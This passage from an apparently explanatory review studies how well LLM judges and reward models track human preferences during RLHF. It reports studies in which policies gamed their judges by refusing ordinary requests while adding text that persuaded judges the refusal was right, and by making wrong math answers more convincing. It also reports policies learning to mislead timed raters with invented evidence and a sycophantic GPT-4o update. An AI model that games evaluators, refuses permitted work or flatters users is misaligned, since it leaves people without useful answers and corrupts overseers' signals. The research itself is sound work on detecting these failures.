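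Ties caused much of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of its comparisons between ordinary answers were ties. On a separate set of 7,000 pairs, asking it to compare the two answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. In a stricter test with four answers per prompt, however, direct comparison did worse than separate scoring for both GPT-4.1-mini (12% against 26%) and GPT-5 (69% against 80%), although the GPT-5 test had only 40 prompts.

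Landesberg also ran a small pilot closer to ordinary best-of-n, in which one Llama model wrote all four answers to each of 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The pooled correlation was 0.70, but the judge's choices achieved only 2% of the possible gain. That figure is very rough with so few prompts, but it fits the expectation that answers from a single policy are hard to tell apart. None of Landesberg's tests repeatedly trains a policy against a judge, so they don't show whether within-prompt agreement falls as KL grows.

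### What to hold fixed

A study of whether optimization lowers agreement has to use the same prompts, sampling temperature, judge prompt and treatment of ties for every policy. The raters' standards also have to stay the same. Stiennon and colleagues checked for drift by including comparisons between supervised summaries and reference summaries in most batches of labels. A change in labelers' preferences on these comparisons would have shown that their standards were changing.

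The kinds of pairs being compared also have to stay the same throughout training. At each stage, the study should collect same-policy pairs and pairs against the unchanged starting policy, and report them separately. Same-policy pairs test whether the judge can still rank the trained policy's outputs, while pairs against the starting policy can expose a bias toward everything the trained policy writes.

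Difficulty changes with the policy, so it can't be fixed in advance, but researchers can estimate it by having several people label each pair. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's results separately for items with different levels of human agreement. Researchers could then compare a judge's performance at 5 nats and at 50 nats on pairs with the same level of human agreement. Relying only on unanimous pairs requires many more labels, since five raters would all agree on about 33% of pairs that split people 80/20 and only 17% of those that split them 70/30. Even estimating a human agreement rate near 60% to within 5 points takes about 370 pairs with two labels each, roughly five times as many as Stiennon and colleagues seem to have had for their RLHF policy.

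Landesberg and Narayan propose a more direct test for bias toward a whole policy. They use a small labeled sample from one policy to learn how to predict reference labels from a judge's scores, then check whether those predictions are right on average for another policy. In their benchmark, the predictions were accurate on average for three ordinary policies but substantially too high for a deliberately unhelpful one. They used GPT-5's labels as the reference, so applying the test to an RLHF run would require a fresh sample of human labels at each KL value of interest.

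## Does a judge that took no part in training stay closer to people?

A held-out judge can detect when a policy has learned to exploit its training judge's errors, because the held-out judge doesn't share some of those errors. It fails when it shares the errors the policy exploits. In two experiments from 2026, policies learned to write bad answers that held-out judges scored about as highly as good ones. Both experiments compared the judges with known correct answers or with another model, so they show that a held-out judge can fail badly but not how often it would agree with people. In an experiment with human raters, a held-out judge's scores stayed close to theirs, but only over five rounds of essay revision.

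### Private and shared errors

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an LLM judge's score as true quality plus a bias term plus random noise. Reward hacking, in this model, is training that raises the bias term instead of quality. With two judges, the errors divide into those that both make and those that only one makes:

training judge's score = quality + shared error + training judge's own error

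held-out judge's score = quality + shared error + held-out judge's own error

Optimization raises the training judge's score through whichever of its terms are easiest to raise. It doesn't target error specific to the held-out judge, because that error isn't part of the training judge's score. The held-out judge's score therefore excludes gains that come from error specific to the training judge, but fully includes gains that come from error the two judges share.

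Suppose these terms vary independently across outputs and follow normal distributions, with a variance of 1 for quality and 0.5 for each kind of error. Outputs that the training judge scores 3 points above average are then only 1.5 points better than average, because shared error and the training judge's own error each add 0.75 points. The held-out judge scores the same outputs 2.25 points above average, which still overstates the improvement by half. It would measure the improvement correctly if none of the training judge's error were shared, and would score the outputs 3 points above average, as the training judge does, if all of it were.

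A judge that took no part in training can still be expected to share some errors with the one that did, because judges learn from overlapping text and often from similar preference data. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, warn that even a group of reward models may all overestimate the same outputs when those outputs are unlike their training data.

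In gold-model experiments, the proxy is trained on the gold model's labels, so it picks up the gold model's mistakes about human preference. Comparing the two models' scores can reveal mistakes the proxy made in copying the gold model, but not the mistakes they share, because a policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores.

A shared error matters only if the policy finds it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports that a flaw's exposure to the policy is a better predictor of whether the policy will find it than the judge's accuracy or false-positive rate. So a held-out judge with poor accuracy on a fixed test could still be useful if the policy rarely writes anything that triggers its flaws.

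### Two halves of the same human data

Bai and colleagues ran an early test of a held-out judge. They split a fixed set of human comparisons in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained policies against one model (the train model) and scored those policies with the other (the test model).

The train and test models' scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model gave the policy a higher average score than the test model did. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. A count of training samples doesn't convert directly into KL, so this result doesn't show at how many nats other training judges should start to fail.

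This test compared the train model's scores with those of another model that had also learned from human choices. A gap between the scores is good evidence that the train model has begun to overrate the policy, because the policy was optimized against the train model and the two models should otherwise differ only by chance. Close scores are much weaker evidence that both models are right. The two halves of the data came from the same crowdworkers judging the same kinds of output. If neither half contained many outputs like those of a heavily optimized policy, both models had to extrapolate and may have erred in the same direction.

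The test therefore gives a rough minimum for the training judge's error. Bai and colleagues' Elo comparison with crowdworkers doesn't show how far the error exceeds that minimum, because it checked the preference model used in training and not a held-out one.

### When the held-out judge supplied the labels

Dai and colleagues used the standard gold-model design to test a training method that discourages outputs unlike the reward model's training data. Their gold model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 57,000 preference pairs. They used it to relabel 30,000 examples, then trained three smaller proxy models on those examples.

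They also measured how often a proxy agreed with the gold model during training. Each pair contained one output from the policy and one from the starting model. They called an output *supported* if a model of the proxy's training data gave every token in it some chance of appearing. The proxy and the gold model agreed on 75.9% of pairs of supported outputs, but only 58.1% of pairs of unsupported outputs. Unsupported outputs became more common as training went on.

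This shows that the training judge agrees less with the held-out judge on unfamiliar text, but not which of them people would agree with. The training judge seems more likely to have failed, since it is smaller and the policy was optimized against it, though some of these outputs may have been unfamiliar to the held-out judge too. Part of the drop in agreement could also come from pairs that were closer in quality.

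Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up differs from real use, in part because human preferences vary more than a model's verdicts. An appendix describes another experiment in a "realistic setting", but its standard is an LLM that emulates human behavior, so it doesn't measure agreement with people either.

A larger study shows how misleading a held-out judge can become in this design. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It scored about 164,000 answers on a scale from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce its scores. Some of these training judges gave a score immediately, while the reasoning judges wrote out their reasoning first. Most of the reasoning judges had also learned to imitate the gold judge's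 written reasoning.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. They used no KL penalty by default because they had found that it didn't help. The gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 new prompts. The table shows each training judge's agreement with the gold judge before any policy training (Krippendorff's alpha, on 738 examples) and the results of training policies against that judge.

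| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Did the gold judge detect reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, given the gold judge's grading criteria | 0.897 | yes |
| 4B, reasoning, not copied from the gold judge | 0.851 | yes |
| 8B, reasoning, not copied from the gold judge | 0.860 | yes |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.859 | no |
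| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.893 | no |

All the policies eventually scored close to the maximum with their own training judges. The gold judge's scores later fell for policies trained with judges that didn't reason, and using a larger training judge only delayed the fall. Policies trained with judges that had copied the gold judge's reasoning kept improving on the gold score, slowly at first and much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

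Agreement on the fixed examples didn't predict these outcomes. The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking that the gold judge detected, while a much smaller judge with lower agreement led to excellent gold scores.

The excellent scores went to bad answers. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused ordinary requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and added text designed to persuade the judge that refusing was correct. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against this, but it still gave the outputs high scores.

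The strategy also worked on a judge that had supplied no labels. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark that Feuer and colleagues studied, GPT-4.1 preferred this 8-billion-parameter policy to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed it above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It scored only 39% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The two policies trained from Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark, so the result also depends on the starting model.

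The same strategy worked on both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, possibly because both come from OpenAI. It worked on GPT-4.1 even though that judge compared pairs of answers instead of scoring single ones and judged different prompts.

No panel of people rated these outputs. Another model served as the standard, and the evidence that it was wrong comes from the researchers' own reading. Still, few people who ask for an essay would prefer a refusal to a competent attempt, so the judges probably agreed with people far less often on these outputs than in the ordinary validation studies.

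The comparison between training judges also suggests a reason for the failure. The gold judge could detect the hacking that resulted when reasoning judges had learned only from its scores, but not when they had also learned to imitate its reasoning. Copying the reasoning may have passed on more of the gold judge's weaknesses, so that a policy that learned to exploit the training judge could also exploit the gold judge. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly. If it is right, the gold judge becomes less useful as a check when the training judge imitates it more closely.

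### Wrong answers that several model families accept

Math problems allow a cleaner test because each has a known answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by self-play on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The model wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the correct answer. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou mostly prevented the model from reasoning at length before it answered, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that training could reinforce.

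On the 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Three training runs gave nearly the same result. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the pass rate barely changed relative to accuracy, so the inflation came from optimizing for the judge's approval.

Zhou then had other models that had taken no part in training judge the same answers. The last column of the table converts Zhou's figures into the chance that a judge would favor a correct answer over a wrong one, with ties split evenly. Random guessing would score 50%.

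| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after self-play | Favors correct over wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% → 91% | 66% → 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% → 83% | 68% → 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 69% → 58% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 60% → 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% → 57% | 64% → 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama must all accept | 44% → 55% | 66% → 54% |

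The held-out judges did a little better than the training judge, but all of them ended up close to guessing. The Llama judge declined for a different reason from the others. Its acceptance of wrong answers rose by only 9 percentage points, but its acceptance of correct answers fell from 75% to 65%.

Requiring several judges to agree helped less than one might hope. After self-play, the three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers. Their separate acceptance rates would predict about 497 if their verdicts were independent. So each judge's own rate of accepting wrong answers accounts for most of the unanimous mistakes, and the correlation between their errors accounts for the rest. The correlation mattered more on programming problems, where Zhou checked answers by running the code. Even before any optimization, three judges unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, 2.4 times the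 rate expected if their errors were independent.

Zhou also trained a policy against all three judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which took no part in that training, rose from 56% to 85%. This was a larger increase than when the policy had trained against a single judge, although Zhou measured it on a smaller set of problems. A policy that has to satisfy several judges may find the errors they share, and another judge is then likely to make them too. Qwen3-14B also comes from the same family as one of the three, so it is a less independent check.

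How far these errors inflate a policy's apparent quality depends on how often the policy is wrong. If a is the policy's accuracy, Zhou shows that

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − a × (share of correct answers rejected)

The difference can therefore never exceed 1 − a. When Zhou let the model reason at length, its accuracy was 84% and the difference was only 9 points after self-play, even though the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers. So a held-out judge could give a strong policy nearly the right overall score while being close to useless on its wrong answers.

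Self-play does not always lead to hacking. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, three of five runs showed the inflation. Qwen3-4B, the held-out judge, accepted 35% of the wrong answers before training. After training, it accepted 62% and 64% in two of the affected runs, while its rate stayed flat in an unaffected run. The held-out judge's rate rose only in runs where the training judge's did, which is evidence that the training made the answers more convincing to other models.

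Only one change restored the judges' accuracy, and it worked by making them less dependent on the answer they were judging. When the judge had to write down its own solution before comparing it with the policy's, it accepted 1% of the wrong answers. A prompt that told it to recompute the solution, but didn't require it to commit to an answer first, left the rate at 72%. The model could solve 93% of the problems by itself, so it had the ability to spot the errors but didn't use it. A judge that commits to its own answer will accept a wrong one only if it makes the same mistake independently. The method works only when the judge can solve the problem and the answer can be matched exactly, which rules out most summaries, essays and conversations.

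Zhou's study measured correctness, not human preference. A person who works through the arithmetic would reject these answers, so the held-out judges would disagree with careful raters on most of them. The study doesn't show what hurried raters would do.

### Stronger judges and other families

In another experiment on GSM8K, fewer of the errors carried over to a different judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning against eight different judges, in 12 combinations. The judges saw no reference answer and didn't reason before giving a verdict. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, then measured how much of its remaining ability to reject wrong answers it lost:

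h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

F is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and F₀ is that share before training. An h of 0 means the share has not changed, and an h of 1 means the judge now accepts every wrong answer. The table shows the 0.5-billion-parameter policy with five of its training judges. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Training judge | AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | h |
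|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 |

Judges with a higher AUC at the start ended with a lower h. Across the 12 combinations, the Spearman correlation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each model family, the larger judge degraded less, but judges of similar size from different families differed a great deal. Even the best judge accepted about one in six wrong answers at the start and nearly half by the end. The policies' accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than 4 points on average in any combination.

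It is less clear what determines how *soon* a judge fails. One theory is that it depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. In the comparison Wang planned in advance, the pairing with the larger gap failed sooner. The 0.5B policy reached an h of 0.3 against the 3B judge at 5 to 7 nats, and the 1.5B policy reached it against the 7B judge at 14 to 16 nats, though the second range comes from only two runs. This result counts against the theory, but 12 combinations weren't enough to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own accuracy. Both ranges are within the distance that Stiennon and colleagues' final summarizers traveled, although those policies trained against a different kind of judge on a different task.

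Wang also tested Llama-3.2-3B, a judge that took no part in those runs, on wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted. Errors found against the weakest Qwen judge hardly transferred, with an h of 0.05 for one policy and −0.18 for the other. Errors found against the two stronger Qwen judges partly transferred, with h from 0.07 to 0.36, but some of these were correct answers that the scoring program had misread.

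The same formula applied to Zhou's figures gives 0.73 for the training judge, 0.65 for Gemma, 0.46 for Qwen3-14B and 0.17 for Llama. Much of what worked on Qwen judges therefore failed on a Llama judge in both studies, but not on Gemma. A held-out judge from another family seems to help in some cases, but these results don't show how to predict which family will make the same mistakes as the training judge.

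Another possible explanation for the pattern in Wang's transfer results is that a policy can exploit many errors peculiar to a weak judge, while a strong judge's errors are mostly ones that other models also make. If so, improving the training judge would make a held-out judge less useful to developers. The evidence for this is slight. When Wang sorted the accepted wrong answers by type, simple arithmetic mistakes were about as common under the strong judge as under the weak ones.

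Wang is the study's only author and discloses that an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, did all the computations and wrote the manuscript under his direction. Like Zhou's study, it used the correct answer as its standard, so the results describe agreement with people only to the extent that people would check the arithmetic.

### Essays scored by people

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had people score the outputs at every stage of optimization. They started with 23 personal essays for college applications. One copy of a language model, the judge, gave an essay written feedback and scores from 1 to 10, and another copy, the author, revised the essay in response. They repeated this for five rounds, with GPT-3.5 in both roles in one set of experiments and GPT-4 in the other.

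The researchers recruited 23 people with a background in the humanities, gave them the same scoring guide as the models, and assigned three of them to each essay. No rater saw two versions of an essay from the same series of revisions.

They also collected scores from an *offline judge*, which used the same model and instructions as the *online judge* whose feedback guided the author. Unlike the online judge, it saw one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts and feedback, and its scores did not affect later revisions. It was therefore a held-out judge working under the same conditions as the human raters.

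With GPT-3.5, the offline judge, which took no part in the optimization, tracked human scores better than the online judge, which did take part. The online judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the online judge's scores then climbed well above the human ones. In the last round, its scores leveled off while the human scores fell. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout.

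People and the online judge disagreed more about some qualities than others. Both saw grammar and punctuation keep improving, but on depth, detail and style, people saw the essays stop improving after one round or get worse in the last few rounds.

Using the same model as author and judge can't fully explain why the online judge inflated its scores. Pan and colleagues suggest that this led both to exploit the same shortcuts, but the offline judge was also that model and didn't inflate its scores. The shared conversation seems to have mattered more. The gap between the online judge's scores and people's was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both saw three rounds instead of one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant, although each of these settings had only 23 essays.

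The result has limited implications for RLHF and DPO because the offline judge differed from the online one in its conversation history, which had caused the inflation. In RLHF, the policy exploits errors in the reward model's weights, and a fresh copy of the same model would repeat all of them. A held-out judge would need different weights, and its training would have to differ in whatever produced the exploited errors.

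The study also changed no weights, so it has no KL figure comparable to those for trained policies. Its five rounds of feedback exert much less optimization pressure than hundreds of training steps. The comparison also uses average scores, which can match even when a judge and people disagree about individual essays.

With GPT-4, the online judge's scores were also inflated, but less, and the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. The stronger model may have been a better judge, a better author or both. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the same model played both roles.

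## Can people and judges agree and both be wrong?

Yes, they can, because reward models learn from human choices and pick up some of the mistakes people make when they choose quickly. If a policy learns to exploit one of those mistakes, the raters and the reward model will both give high scores to outputs that are worse than they look. In the main experiment on this, three RLHF runs raised human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points with almost no gain in correctness. A later re-run casts doubt on how typical that result is.

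High agreement at the end of training can mean that the judge's verdicts still reflect quality, or that the judge and the raters respond to the same surface features. Telling these apart requires another standard, such as an answer key or ratings from people given much more time to evaluate the responses.

### Raters with three or ten minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with known answers. (A different Wen and colleagues studied reward-model accuracy.) In QuALITY, the policy picks one of two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argues for its choice. The answer key comes from three to five people who had no time limit. In APPS, the policy writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes every test the dataset has for that problem, 34 on average.

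The researchers used PPO to train Llama-2-7B on the questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B on the programs. Both models are now several generations old. For the questions, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For the programs, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because raters in a pilot study mostly wrote a few simple tests, averaging 2.4 per program.

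Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the answers. They had the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten computer science and electronics students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts, and none of them knew which policy had written which answer or program.

| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, task-specific reward model | Programs |
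|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before → after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved, before → after RLHF | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a drop of 1.8 points for the general reward model. After training with the task-specific reward model, raters were less accurate than chance.

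The last row covers only items that both policies got wrong, about 100 in each column, so each rise of 18 to 24 points has a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The raters tried at least as hard after RLHF as before it. They used their full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

The trained policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote. One program passed all four of its rater's tests but only 27% of the dataset's tests.

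Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on correctness. Those policies did become more accurate, and raters' approval of wrong outputs rose much less. But overall approval rose only slightly or fell, so these raters would have been a poor guide to which kind of training worked better. The paper gives no KL figures, so its results are hard to place on the same scale as the summarization experiments.

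### A re-run with the full story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the code behind these experiments and argue that faults in the training set-up may have produced much of the effect. During training, the policy was given only about the first 482 tokens of each story. GPT-4o judged that, for 88.6% of the training set, the shortened story didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all. The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer and wasn't rewarded for finding it, so it could improve its score only by sounding right.

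They first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose but accuracy didn't. Then they gave both models the full story, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they gave the new policy the shortened stories, accuracy fell back to near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The change of model or prompts must therefore have removed that pattern, while the full story accounts for most of the gain in accuracy.

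In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers defend the design by saying that many developers truncate long inputs, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates people who don't have time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never explains this. A table in its appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs without a passage, but a reader could easily miss the implication.

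The re-run is good evidence that the original experiment overstates how often ordinary RLHF teaches a policy to mislead, at least on reading questions. It is much weaker evidence against the finding that people can be misled. The human raters had the passage and still approved about two-thirds of the trained policies' wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether their improved policy's wrong answers, 28% of the total, were more convincing than before. They also don't dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

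The programming result is less affected. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut off, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code. Even so, Chandna and colleagues would be "somewhat surprised" if this explained most of the effect. A separate weakness is that the result depends on ten students.

### Confident answers hide errors

People also miss errors in text that nobody has optimized to fool them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some outputs cautious and uncertain, and others authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers marked each output for several kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

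| Style of output | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. The researchers' percentages come from only about 50 to 60 outputs per style, too few to establish that assertive outputs contain more errors than cautious ones. But the crowdworkers' undercount in assertive text is far too large to be chance.

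Crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Judging by the study's pay rates, though, they seem to have spent about three minutes or less on each pair of outputs. They had to look for seven kinds of error in that time, so many probably didn't check much.

When Hosking and colleagues asked other crowdworkers to rate quality, factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals did. Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68. People could be rewarding confidence, or better answers could also sound more confident, and the study can't separate the two explanations. If people do reward confidence, a reward model trained on their ratings will too, and the two will agree closely even when both overrate confident errors.

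Some evidence suggests that RLHF makes this worse. Llama 2 13B, which was trained with RLHF, was more assertive than the other models at a given quality rating. But it also differed from them in size, data and developer, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

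According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Both users' ratings and paid raters' choices can favor agreeable replies. According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people labeling Anthropic's preference data tended to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs.

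Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, citing four employees, reports that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to come back daily. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called that "the wrong call."

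Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and some were more worried about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic.

In this case, automated evaluations and a small group of users both favored the update, while some expert testers had doubts. We can't conclude from one case that such doubts are usually right, and a company has little reason to write about launches where they proved unfounded. OpenAI hasn't published an agreement rate or said how far the update moved the model in KL divergence.

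### Quick preference or careful judgment?

In these cases, two kinds of human judgment disagreed, and a study of model judges has to choose which to use as its standard.

The best argument for using quick preferences is that they measure what people want from the product. A joke or a bedtime story has no correct answer, and a panel of experts would mostly replace the readers' taste with its own. Quick votes can also be collected from thousands of people, whereas the careful ratings in Hosking and colleagues' study came from the three researchers. A reward model is trained to predict the kind of choice in its training data. If it matches quick raters but careful raters object, the problem is in the labels, and improving the model's accuracy on them won't help.

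The argument for careful judgment is that people usually want good answers and approve of bad ones only because they haven't noticed the problem. Someone who approves a program after ten minutes would withdraw that approval when it crashed. Preferences can also change over time even when nothing in an answer is strictly false. In its first statement about the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Optimization strengthens the argument because it rewards whatever quick raters overlook, so quick and careful judgments can diverge during training.

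The choice can change a judge's measured agreement completely. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, each verdict was either approval or rejection, so the raters' error rates show how often quick verdicts matched the answer key or the full set of tests:

| Timed raters' agreement with the correct verdict | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 59.2% | 51.8% |
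| Questions, task-specific reward model | 57.1% | 41.5% |
| Programs | 68.7% | 54.3% |

A judge that was always right would agree with the timed raters on 57.1% of the questions at the start of the task-specific run and 41.5% at the end, so it would seem to be failing. A judge that copied all of the raters' mistakes would stay at 100%. Measured against the answer key, the first judge would stay at 100% and the second would fall from 57.1% to 41.5%. A more realistic judge that matched the raters on 90% of the trained policy's answers could be right on at most 51.5% of them, even if the raters were wrong in every disagreement.

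The reward for programs shows the same reversal with real judges. Its verdicts, based on two easy tests, had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between raters. The full set of 34 tests had a correlation of only 0.49 with the raters' verdicts, so measuring judges by their agreement with raters would favor the two easy tests over the full set.

Careful judgment is the better standard for checkable claims, and quick preference is defensible for style and taste. Most chatbot answers involve both, so a study could collect quick votes on every pair and careful verdicts on a random subset at each stage of training. If a judge's agreement with the quick votes held steady while its agreement with the careful verdicts fell, the policy would probably be learning to persuade.

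More time and better tools don't guarantee a careful verdict. The students could run each program, but they mostly tried simple inputs, and the policy had been trained with a reward for passing simple tests. A tool that checks quotations against the passage would catch invented quotations but miss a real one that doesn't support the answer.

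## What does judge error do to gold-model curves?

Judge error can flatten a gold-model curve or move its peak. If a judge makes random mistakes at a constant rate, the curve of quality against KL gets flatter but peaks in the same place. If the judge overrates the policy more as KL grows, the peak moves to a higher KL, and overoptimization seems to start later than it does in human ratings. In the formula that usually fits reinforcement learning, underestimating one coefficient by a sixth can move the peak from about 100 nats to 400. Human ratings can correct the curve, but only at the KL values where they were collected.

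### The curves Gao and colleagues fitted

Gao and colleagues took their gold model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. They trained the proxies on 90,000 comparisons that the gold model had labeled without noise, held out another 10,000 for testing, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

KL behaves like a squared distance, so they plotted the gold score R against its square root, d = √KL. Two formulas fitted the results:

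best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Roughly, α measures how much gold score each unit of distance brings early on, and β measures how quickly that return shrinks.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is more approximate. It can't hold near the start of training because its slope is infinite at d = 0, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

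Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, as a 6-billion-parameter policy reached its best gold score at almost the same KL as the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

These regularities concern the gold model's scores. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects the proxy's failures on outputs unlike its training data. If the gold model fails on the same outputs, the fitted β leaves out those failures and is smaller than the β that human ratings would give.

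In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", the right answer. With 30,000 samples, or about 9.3 nats, it picked a description of a pothole. The gold model gave the sponge 0.48 and the pothole 0.55, so judged by gold score, 30,000 samples gave a better answer than 10. A person who knows the riddle would surely prefer the sponge. Gao and colleagues include the example to show that scores for a single question are erratic, and one riddle isn't enough to tell how often the gold model errs.

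Gao and colleagues' caveats include the "substantial correlation between RMs" (reward models) mentioned earlier. They also advise caution in extrapolating the fits to more capable policies. The policies they studied were too weak to actively manipulate the proxy, and they think the scaling laws may break down for policies that can. Liu and colleagues trained policies in 2026 that learned to add text that persuaded judges to accept a refusal, which is much closer to that case.

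### Random errors

If a judge matches people on 70% of pairs at every stage of training and its errors favor neither policy, every lead in win rate shrinks to 40% of its true size. In the table, which uses invented numbers, people like the policy best at d = 6. The last column shows a judge whose errors also favor neither policy, but whose agreement with people falls from 80% to 75%, 65% and 60%.

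| d | Win rate, people | Win rate, judge with constant agreement | Win rate, judge with falling agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 53.2% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 63% | 55.2% | 56.5% |
| 6 | 65% | 56.0% | 54.5% |
| 8 | 61% | 54.4% | 52.2% |

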